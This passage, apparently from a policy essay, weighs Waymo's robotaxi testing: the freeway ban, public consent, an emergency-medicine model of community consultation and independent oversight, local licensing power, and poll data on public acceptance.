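The argument is much weaker for freeways. Waymo's human benchmark excludes them, so its published record can't show whether the November ban will cause injuries or prevent them. Many passengers can also make the same trip on surface streets, where Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week. Delay does far less harm under a narrow restriction like this one than under a general ban.

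The opposing argument is that the public never agreed to take part in the test. Passengers choose to get into a robotaxi, but a worker behind a row of cones has no such choice. Riders also seem to trust the cars more than people outside them do. The Assembly's paper cites a Berkeley survey in which 72.5% of riders trusted the cars' safety, while 51% of San Francisco's pedestrians and cyclists trusted the cars.

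Companies testing self-driving cars can't ask every pedestrian for consent, and newly licensed human drivers don't have to. Emergency medicine has a better model than individual consent. American rules allow some trials on patients who can't consent, such as people in cardiac arrest, if researchers first consult the community and publish their plans. An independent committee must also monitor the results. A permit for self-driving cars could meet similar conditions if the company published its evidence and someone outside the company could stop the test.

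Consultation matters less if the people consulted can't affect the decision. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state to reject Waymo's plan for commercial service throughout the city, citing cars that had blocked traffic. The state approved the service that August. Britain gives local authorities more say, because a taxi-like service needs the local licensing authority's consent.

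Gates may also speed up adoption by making people more willing to accept the machines. In a 2026 poll, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for such requirements, and poll answers may not predict how people react to a crash. Still, the case for expanding quickly depends on decades of future driving, and spending a few months testing how the cars handle lane closures would take up little of that time.
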